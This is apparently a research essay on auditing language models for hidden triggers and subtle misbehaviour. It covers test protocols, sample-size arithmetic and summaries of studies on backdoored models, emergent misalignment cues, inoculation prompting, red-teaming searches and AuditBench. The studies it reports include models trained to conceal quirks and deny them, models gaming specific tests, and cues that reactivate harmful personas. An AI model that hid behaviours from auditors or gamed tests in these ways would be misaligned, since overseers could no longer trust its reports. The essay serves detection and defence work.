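Suppose 1% of a product's replies contain insecure code. A gibberish string with a lift of 0.8 that appears in one prompt in a million accounts for 0.008% of those replies. An ordinary phrase with a lift of 0.03 that appears in a tenth of prompts accounts for 30% of them. A search for reliable triggers would rank the gibberish far above the phrase. That ranking is sensible for someone worried about attackers, but it doesn't help someone trying to fix the product.

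The lift in this formula is hard to estimate from usage records because phrases tend to appear with other text that may also affect the behavior. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) distinguishes a phrase's natural effect, which includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies it, from its isolated effect, in which the rest of the text has the same distribution with and without the phrase. The paper is about the effects of text on human readers, but the distinction works equally well for models.

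For example, suppose 80% of prompts containing "quick fix" ask for a short script, compared with 20% of prompts without the phrase. Without the phrase, a model skips a security check in 30% of short scripts and 5% of other programs. Adding the phrase raises each rate by 5 percentage points. In the records, the model skips the check in 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 10% = 30% of prompts with the phrase and 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10% of those without it. The natural difference is therefore 20 points, while the isolated effect is 5 points.

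An insertion test would find the 5 points, but in general its result depends on which texts the auditor inserts the phrase into. Lin and colleagues define one version of the isolated effect over all texts and another over only the texts in which the phrase occurs naturally. The second version belongs in the formula. An auditor can estimate it by removing the phrase from real prompts that contain it and measuring how far the rate falls.

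Someone who has only the records and can't run the model must instead describe the rest of each text statistically and adjust for it. Lin and colleagues show that a crude description leaves out things that affect the outcome, but a very detailed one makes it hard to find comparable texts with and without the phrase.

Explaining a single incident requires still more evidence. On Mackie's account, the experts who blame the short circuit for the fire are claiming that it occurred, that the other conditions it needed were present, and that nothing else sufficient for the fire was present. If a model leaks a password and the prompt contains a known trigger, the auditor still has to check whether the rest of the prompt would have produced the leak anyway. The auditor can test this directly by removing the trigger from that prompt and sampling many replies.

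Asking a model for its reasons is an unreliable way to find out what caused its behavior. Pawar and colleagues found that in 57.6% of the advisor decisions, a feature the model hadn't named had a higher necessity score than at least one of the three it had named. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026), two models judged who was at fault in stories about ethical disputes. Adding a suggestion that the storyteller was in the wrong reduced a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, and a Gemma model's from 76.2% to 72.6%. The suggestion was explicitly mentioned in 113 of 500 replies from the DeepSeek model and only 4 of 500 from the Gemma model.

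### Luck in a large search

All of this assumes that the measured reliability is roughly right. For a fragment that has just won a search, it usually isn't.

Suppose a searcher has 5,000 candidates, none of which has any effect, and the behavior appears in 10% of replies regardless. The searcher tries each candidate on ten contexts. The chance that a given candidate coincides with the behavior at least five times is:

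Σ C(10, *j*) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ʲ for *j* from 5 to 10 = 0.0016

C(10, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* of the ten contexts show the behavior. Multiplying by 5,000 gives about eight candidates that seem to work at least half the time. The chance that at least one of them succeeds six times or more is slightly above 50%. Someone who saw only that candidate would think it had raised the rate from 10% to 60%.

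The number eight also depends on the choice of contexts. If the searcher tests every candidate in the same ten contexts, and the behavior happens to appear 20% of the time in them, about 164 useless candidates will succeed at least five times.

These numbers are realistic. The search against Jev could try up to 5,000 suffixes on ten documents, and GCG tries more than 5,000 candidates in its first ten steps. The Jev search largely avoided this error because its documents never flipped without a suffix. GCG compares losses instead of counting successes, but the candidate with the lowest loss on a small batch will still tend to look better than it is.

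One remedy is to require more successes from each candidate. Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% would require at least seven successes out of ten, but a real trigger with a reliability of 0.6 would pass that test only 38% of the time. It is usually better to keep the threshold of five successes and retest whatever passes. If the 5,000 candidates included one such trigger, it would have an 83% chance of passing, along with the eight that pass by chance. In 100 new contexts, the trigger should succeed about 60 times and each of the others about 10. The chance that any of the eight would reach 20 is under 2%.

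### A test protocol

The following steps test the effect of inserting a candidate that a search has already found. To learn whether training installed it, an auditor still needs a reference model or the training data. Suppose the candidate is five tokens long and seems to make a model recommend one company's products.

The auditor first tests the candidate on held-out contexts of kinds chosen in advance: 100 chats, 100 coding tasks, 100 documents to summarize and 100 agent logs. The model recommends the company in 10% of them without the candidate and 60% with it. With so many new contexts, luck in the search can no longer explain the difference. But the auditor can use these contexts for only one round, because adjusting the candidate after seeing the results and testing it on them again would make them part of the search.

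Placebo fragments rule out the possibility that any insertion would have had the same effect. They should have the same length and position as the candidate and look about as strange. For example, a gibberish candidate should be compared with other gibberish, and a readable sentence with an irrelevant one. If the candidate alters existing text, such as the date in a system prompt, the placebo should be a rewording that changes an equal share of the tokens. The auditor should use at least three placebos, because any one might have an effect of its own. If the placebos raise the rate from 10% to 20% on average, 10 points of the candidate's 50-point increase come from disturbing the prompt, and its lift over placebo is 0.40.

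Deleting tokens one at a time shows which parts of the candidate matter. Suppose the rate stays near 60% when the auditor deletes the first, second or fourth token but falls to 20% without the third or the fifth. The other three probably have little or no effect, and a filter that looked for the full string would miss shorter versions that work just as well. The auditor should also test the third and fifth tokens by themselves, because deleting a token that appears twice can have no effect even if the token matters. In one of the backdoored Gemma models, a punctuation mark at both ends of the trigger was enough to set off the behavior, so deleting either copy might have changed nothing.

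Replacing tokens as well as deleting them is useful, because the method of removal affects the result. Pawar and colleagues altered the feature that two Claude models had named first. The choice of advisor changed 61.5% of the time when they replaced the feature with a contrasting value and 53.1% of the time when they blanked it out.

Paraphrasing the candidate separates the effect of its wording from the effect of its meaning. If several rewordings all give a rate near 60%, the meaning is probably what matters, and blocking the exact string would not stop rewordings from triggering the behavior. If they all fall to the placebo rate, the auditor can rule out the meaning as a sufficient explanation. A single failed paraphrase is weak evidence against the meaning, because it may have lost the part the model was responding to.

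These steps take 6,000 replies, with one reply per context for the unaltered prompt, the candidate, three placebos, five deletions and five paraphrases. The auditor should also run the same procedure on a fragment that certainly works and one that certainly doesn't, as Yang and colleagues did with their questions about patients' gender. If the procedure misses an obvious effect, the auditor can't use it to rule out a subtle one.

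The last step is to report the worst case alongside the average. An average lift over placebo of 0.40 could come from a lift of 0.55 in each of chats, coding tasks and summaries, and −0.05 in agent logs. With 100 contexts of each kind, the margin of error for agent logs is about 0.1, so the candidate may have no effect there or a slight one in either direction. The agent-log result rules out the claim that the candidate works in any context, which the average alone would not have done.

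Philosophers disagree about whether such a fragment counts as a cause. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Nancy Cartwright required a cause to raise the probability of its effect in every background context. John Dupré required only that it do so on average in a representative sample, as a randomized trial would measure. Dupré imagined a rare gene that makes smoking protect people from lung cancer, and doubted that discovering it would stop anyone from saying that smoking causes cancer. The encyclopedia concludes that the two sides disagree about how to use the word "cause", not the facts. An auditor can avoid the dispute by publishing the lift for each kind of context. The auditor can also investigate the failure in agent logs by adding features of the chats to the logs, such as a direct question from a user, and checking whether the candidate begins to work.

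## Subtle behaviors and triggers made of meaning

The candidate in the test protocol raised the rate of a behavior from 10% to 60%, and a judge could spot that behavior by looking for a company's name. Auditors also worry about behaviors that are much harder to spot, such as flattering some users a little more than others, slightly favoring one group of job applicants, or writing slightly worse code for certain customers.

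A gradient search needs target words, but flattery has no standard opening to use as a target. Two insecure programs may not share any lines, so Microsoft's scanner needed a code-checking tool to detect that kind of backdoor. An auditor can have a language model judge each reply, but judging tone this way produces more errors than searching for a fixed phrase. The increase in the behavior is also small, so random variation can easily hide it or produce a similar one.

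### What a small lift costs

To compare the rate of a behavior with and without a fragment, an auditor needs roughly this many replies in each arm:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ is the rate without the fragment and *p*₁ the rate with it. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting a rise from 5% to 8% takes about 1,100 replies in each arm. For a rise from 5% to 90%, the approximation is no longer accurate, but an exact test needs five replies in each arm. Because the formula divides by the square of the rise, halving the rise roughly quadruples the number of replies needed.

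A search has to do this for every candidate. Testing 1,000 candidates against a shared baseline would take about 1.1 million replies, and about 25 useless candidates would still appear to raise the rate. Making even one false alarm unlikely would require a stricter threshold and about 3.2 million replies in total.

With a strong trigger, the auditor can avoid most of this testing by screening candidates on ten contexts and retesting the few that do well. This doesn't work for a weak trigger. In ten contexts, a fragment that raises the rate to 8% produces the behavior at least once 57% of the time, and a useless fragment does so 40% of the time. Keeping only the fragments that produce the behavior at least once would therefore discard 43% of these weak triggers and only 60% of the useless fragments.

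The judge's errors make a real difference harder to detect. If the judge misses 10% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others, true rates of 5% and 8% appear as 14% and 16.4%, and the auditor needs about 3,500 replies in each arm. If a fragment doesn't trigger the behavior but makes replies chattier, and this raises the judge's false-positive rate from 10% to 13%, the measured rate rises by almost three points. Collecting more replies won't remove that error.

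Running every context both with and without the fragment reduces the number of replies needed when the model usually answers a given context the same way. If the fragment starts the behavior in 4% of contexts and stops it in 1%, the lift is again 0.03, but about 430 contexts (860 replies) are enough to detect it.

Keeping the judge's full scores can also reduce the number of replies needed to detect a small effect. Anthropic's evaluation tool Bloom covers behaviors such as delusional sycophancy, and its elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. Suppose flattery scores average 4, with a standard deviation of 2 and a roughly normal distribution, and a fragment raises the average to 4.5. Detecting this change would take about 820 replies in each arm if we compared the shares scoring at least 7, but about 250 if we compared the averages.

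### Finding effects of a few percentage points

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) searched for effects of this size in seven models that made decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. For each task, a language model read 30 of the inputs and proposed attributes that might affect the decision, such as an applicant's religion or the formality of the writing. It also wrote instructions for adding and removing each attribute, so that the researchers could create two versions of every application. A quality check then removed 42% of the proposed attributes, mainly to exclude edits that also changed something else.

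The researchers tested the remaining attributes on 766 to 2,500 inputs each and corrected for the number of attributes. They stopped a test early if the evidence was strong or a significant result had become very unlikely, which saved about a third of the cost. The effects they reported ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often for members of minority religions. The models rarely cited these attributes in their written reasoning, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed most of the effects.

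To check the method, the researchers gave a model secret instructions to favor or disfavor certain applicants. The method detected 34 of 40 such biases, and always got the direction right.

Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because strict tests filter out borderline findings. That is a good reason to think they missed some biases, but the sizes of effects that pass a strict test tend to be overestimated. A third of the reported effects also have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which is odd for results that passed a stricter test. This may be because the intervals don't account for the pairing of the inputs.

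These tasks were also easier than detecting flattery, because each decision was a yes or a no and needed no judge. But testing attributes has a large advantage over testing strings, because a single hypothesis such as "formal writing" covers an enormous number of possible fragments.

### Reconstructing a semantic trigger

A semantic trigger is a meaning, such as a topic or a belief about the date, that many different strings can express. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a model's internal states, given only the response that the trigger produces. They reasoned that a model that refuses to discuss fruit probably represents "this is about fruit" internally before it refuses. Adding that representation while the model processes an unrelated prompt should then cause the refusal, and identifying what the representation means should reveal the trigger.

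Their simplest method computes the gradient of the loss for the known response on ordinary prompts. It then scores each feature of a sparse autoencoder by how closely the feature lines up with that gradient. Their most successful method learns a steering vector built from as few features as possible:

minimize over *v*: Loss(response; ordinary prompts with *Dv* added) + λ × Σ|*v*ⱼ|

The list *v* gives the strength of each feature, and *D* converts it into a change in the model's internal state. The second term pushes most of the strengths to zero. The researchers then read the labels of the features with nonzero strengths.

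They tested the methods on three backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each of which gives a fixed response when its trigger appears. The triggers were fruit, fruit combined with snow sports, and astrology combined with prophetic language. On held-out prompts, the backdoors activated 91% to 96% of the time with the trigger and at most 1% of the time without it.

For the fruit backdoor, all the steering vectors had features related to fruit. For the snow-and-fruit backdoor, the first vector had features for both among its top three. The gradient method first found only snow, but it found fruit when the researchers switched to prompts that already mentioned snow.

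The astrology test was blind. One researcher planted the backdoor and another, who knew only the response, looked for the trigger. The top eight features from the internal method included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also email and medical conditions. The second researcher wrote prompts with different combinations of these features and identified the trigger by seeing which prompts produced the response.

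The methods failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained a model on documents describing a fictional discovery that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They then searched for what makes the model warn against bananas. The four steering vectors produced the warning, but none had a peanut feature among its top features.

The methods also did badly on an ordinary fact in the unmodified model. They were given "Phobos and Deimos" as the answer to a request for two moons, and should have recovered Mars. The gradient method's top ten features included one about Martian minerals at only one of three layers, alongside features about punishment and garbage. The steering vectors made the model produce the answer, but not through any feature recognizably about Mars.

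Qin and colleagues suggest that realistic mechanisms may be harder to reconstruct, or that the methods may not be robust enough. The model may be one that would have phrased the response differently from the one they supplied. The sparse autoencoder came from the original model, so it may have fit the banana model poorly. The true trigger may also not correspond to a small set of features.

They regard the successes as weak evidence, partly because the responses contained clues to the triggers. For example, the refusal about fruit mentioned fruit, although the gradient method still worked when they supplied only "I won't answer". The failures resemble the problem of unintended triggers in string searches, because many different changes to a model's internal state can produce the same output.

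### Misbehavior cued by resemblance to training data

A model can have a semantic trigger that nobody planted. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can make it give harmful or hateful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studies three remedies that appear to prevent it: mixing the bad examples with harmless ones, training on harmless examples afterward, and rewriting the training prompts so that the bad behavior seems acceptable.

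They asked eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and measured the share of misaligned answers. Then they repeated the questions with a cue that made the prompt resemble the bad training examples.

| Training | Model | Cue | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | A sea or fishing theme | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
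| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | A request to answer as a Python string | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same mixture | GPT-4.1 | The same request | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | The same request | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code, requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | A statement that the answer is for a class | near 0% | 7.1% |

The cues did not ask for anything harmful. In the training data of the model trained on recipes, only the fish recipes were poisonous. When asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, this model gave no misaligned answers, but when the question was about a fishing trip, it gave them 8.7% of the time.

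Training on harmless chats afterward worked much better than mixing. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the remaining rate of 0.41% is ten times the rate without the cue, but the absolute increase is so small that reliably detecting it would take about 2,600 answers with the cue and 2,600 without. The teaching cue hardly affected GPT-4o, whose rate was only 0.3%, so the same training data doesn't give every model the same trigger.

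Inoculation prompting is one way to make bad behavior seem acceptable. Developers use a system prompt during training to request or explain the behavior, hoping that the model will attribute it to the prompt and not show it otherwise. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that described the assistant as malicious. Afterward, even system prompts instructing the model to be honest produced misaligned answers. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on a model trained on secure code, so they passed the test of comparison with a reference model.

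Another experiment used 90 examples in which the assistant answered personal questions as Hitler would have, always in an unusual format. The researchers trained ten models with a system prompt about adopting unexpected characters in role-play, and analyzed the nine in which this suppressed the persona. Given both the unusual format and the training prompt, the models almost always called themselves Hitler. Some prompts with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back, as did some that shared only a few words with the training prompt. One role-play prompt worked 90% of the time in some models and never in others. These models differed only in their random training seed, so even someone with all the training data could not have predicted exactly which prompts would work.

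Inoculation was safer when the model wrote its own training answers. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, the training prompt led to misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Prompts with similar wording but a harmless or opposite meaning had no observed effect.

A search over fixed strings would be poorly suited to finding these behaviors and triggers. The misaligned answers range from sexism to dangerous advice, so no single opening phrase could serve as the target. A search might find one phrase about fishing, but its lift of a few points would rank it far below a gibberish string that forces a particular reply. If the developer filtered out that phrase, every other reference to the sea would still trigger the behavior. The format cues are also easy to overlook because they change how the model should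 answer, not what the user is asking.

### Searching over descriptions

Some newer methods search over descriptions of prompts instead of strings. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, built SURF, which needs only black-box access and a written description of the unwanted behavior. It starts with attributes that a language model has extracted from a large set of ordinary prompts, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "asks for a yes or no". In each round, SURF samples up to five attributes at a time, has a language model write prompts that fit them, and has a judge score the replies from 0 to 100. It keeps the highest-scoring prompts and weights each attribute by:

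*w*(*a*) = the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have attribute *a*

If formal vocabulary appears in two kept prompts that scored 90 and 80, and cooking appears in one that scored 40, formal vocabulary gets a weight of 170 and cooking gets 40. The next round will sample formal vocabulary about four times as often as cooking. The judge doesn't need to compare replies with a target string.

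SURF found that Claude Haiku 4.5 would deny that 5 + 8 = 13 and then give 13 as the correct answer. Of 75 prompts from searches for unwarranted contradiction, 52% led Haiku to contradict the user wrongly, compared with 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. The search ranked these prompts highest, so the percentages don't estimate how often users would see the behavior. But when the researchers reworded each of the top 45 prompts 20 times, the failure rates fell only slightly and mostly stayed in the tens of percent.

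Murray and colleagues also traced some of these behaviors to their causes in Tülu 3, a model with public training data. Its developers had included about 250 examples that correct false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model then rejected true claims in the same format, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the researchers retrained models with fewer of these examples, or with added examples of true claims, the error became less common. Because these experiments changed the training itself, they are much stronger evidence about what the model learned from it than any number of successful prompts.

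*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for whole categories of prompts. It samples many realistic prompts from each category and averages the scores of the replies, which favors categories that trigger the behavior reliably. The researchers tested seven models against 12 principles of good conduct. In one case, questions about future technology were far more likely to produce claims that AI would rule humanity when they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. Testing the language, topic and format separately could have missed most of that effect.

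### Models that learn to write prompts

An investigator model takes a description of a behavior and writes a complete prompt meant to elicit it. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained such models mainly against Llama-3.1-8B. They first collected ordinary prompts and the target model's replies, and trained the investigator to predict the prompt from the reply. They then had it write several prompts for each desired reply and trained it to prefer those that made the reply more likely. In later rounds, they penalized prompts that resembled earlier ones, to encourage variety.

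This spreads the computation for the search over many behaviors, whereas GCG has to start again for each target. When a behavior has no fixed wording, a first model writes a reply that fits the description, and the investigator looks for a prompt that would produce that reply.

With 25 attempts at each target, the investigators elicited 85% of a set of common misconceptions and 81% of a set of disturbed behaviors based on a psychiatric manual. They also succeeded on all 50 harmful requests in another test. For misconceptions, an investigator with only the first stage of training reached 82%, so the later stages added little. Llama-3.1-8B judged its own replies in the tests of misconceptions and disturbed behaviors, which makes those rates less trustworthy.

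The bigger problem for an auditor is that some of the prompts lead the model into the behavior. Some investigators learned mostly to tell the model to repeat the desired text. Many of the successful prompts for harmful requests told the model to play a criminal, and one prompt for the misconception that vampire bites turn people into vampires was a first-person story about being bitten. If the model continues that story, it is following the user's lead, which is weak evidence that it believes the misconception. A better example is a prompt that asked how matadors provoke bulls, to which the model replied by suggesting that the cape's color helped.

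A prompt that triggers the behavior without asking for it may not work in other contexts. As with ARCA's results, the auditor knows only that one complete prompt works, and still has to find which part or property of it matters and test that in other contexts. Rahn and colleagues address part of the problem during the search with a filter model that measures how explicitly each prompt asks for bad behavior.

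Rare behaviors are harder to search for because nearly every attempt earns no reward, which leaves the investigator nothing to learn from. The talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* explains that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, uses sample replies from a separate model to provide a smoother reward. The lab's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes the resulting measure as a lower bound on how often and how strongly replies fit a description. The talk also describes preliminary work that varies features of the discovered prompts one by one, which is the step needed to get from a prompt to a trigger.

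### Forecasting behaviors too rare to observe

An auditor may also want to know how likely a behavior is to appear among millions of prompts when it never appeared in a test of a thousand. Jones and colleagues estimate this from the test prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. They found that −log(−log *p*) rises roughly linearly with log *n*, where *p* is the elicitation probability for the top one in *n* prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it to larger *n*.

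Suppose the top prompt in 100 has a probability of 0.001 and the top prompt in 1,000 has a probability of 0.01. Their negative logarithms are 6.9 and 4.6, so each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies the negative logarithm by two thirds. The top prompt in 100,000 should then have a negative logarithm of about 2.05, or a probability of 0.13.

When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. That is accurate enough to warn a developer but not to set a precise limit. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to rank highest.

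Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which a single run of the model can provide. Flattery isn't tied to a specific sentence or keyword. When the researchers counted any reply with useful instructions, they had to sample at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million in all. An auditor of flattery would need a similar number of samples, and still couldn't tell from the forecast which feature of the worst prompts was responsible.

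Jones and colleagues point out that searching directly for a behavior has the opposite weaknesses. The search can find prompts too unusual to occur in practice and miss real ones by looking in the wrong place.

### Audits of models with hidden quirks

Contests and benchmarks with known answers show how well auditors can find a behavior they haven't been told about. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others, such as giving only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic, need a particular context. They also trained the models not to disclose these behaviors.

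An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. It reliably identified flattery because the models flattered users in ordinary replies. A behavior that seems subtle in any one reply can be easy to find if it appears in every reply.

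The most useful tools had a second model write many varied inputs and returned all the results to the agent. The best of these tools had the audited model continue plain text outside the chat format, and it raised the agent's success rate to 58.0%. Tools that examined the audited model's internal states helped on some models but did worse overall.

The agent rarely found the preference for Anthropic's researchers through chat alone. When it could have the model write the user's side of conversations, it identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the models treated people from different companies. Microsoft's scanner relies on the same tendency of models to reproduce their training data, but here the agent identified the trigger's meaning without having to search for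 recurring strings.

Success depended strongly on how the researchers had trained the models. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. It was 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. On this second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

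The agent also often failed to use good evidence, and it was better at confirming hypotheses than at thinking of them. In one case, internal features pointed to programming problems and their input formats, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never discovered that the model was writing code to pass specific tests.

All 56 models had a hidden behavior, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. With ten guesses allowed, a real audit could produce nine false leads for every correct one, and each would need testing.

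### Which parts of the search scale

A language model can propose hundreds of attributes from a few dozen inputs, and each attribute covers far more prompts than any fixed string. But better proposals don't reduce the number of replies needed to test each attribute, because that number depends on the size of the effect.

However, auditors can use the same replies to test several hypotheses. If they include each of 12 factors in a random half of the prompts, then for each factor, about 1,100 of 2,200 replies will come from prompts that include it and 1,100 from prompts that don't. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues measured how 12 features of a model's environment affected unsanctioned behavior in *Propensity Inference*. They estimated the effects with statistical models and took precautions against circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to choose an effect and to measure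 it.

Combinations of attributes are much harder to find. A hundred attributes form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Suppose two attributes each appear in half the prompts, and a behavior rises from 5% to 8% only when they occur together. Each attribute alone then appears to raise the rate by only 1.5 points, which takes about 3,800 replies in each arm to detect. Searches such as SURF can find combinations when the effect is strong enough for a judge to notice in individual replies, but they would probably miss a slight bias.

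Access to the training data helps most, because it limits what an auditor has to try. Most of the cues that Dubiński and colleagues found resembled the bad examples or the prompts that accompanied them in training. A developer can rewrite standard safety questions in the style of each training dataset and compare the model's answers with those of a model trained without that dataset. A buyer can only try to make the finished model reproduce something like its training data, and AuditBench suggests that this helps much less when the developer has trained the model to hide its behavior.
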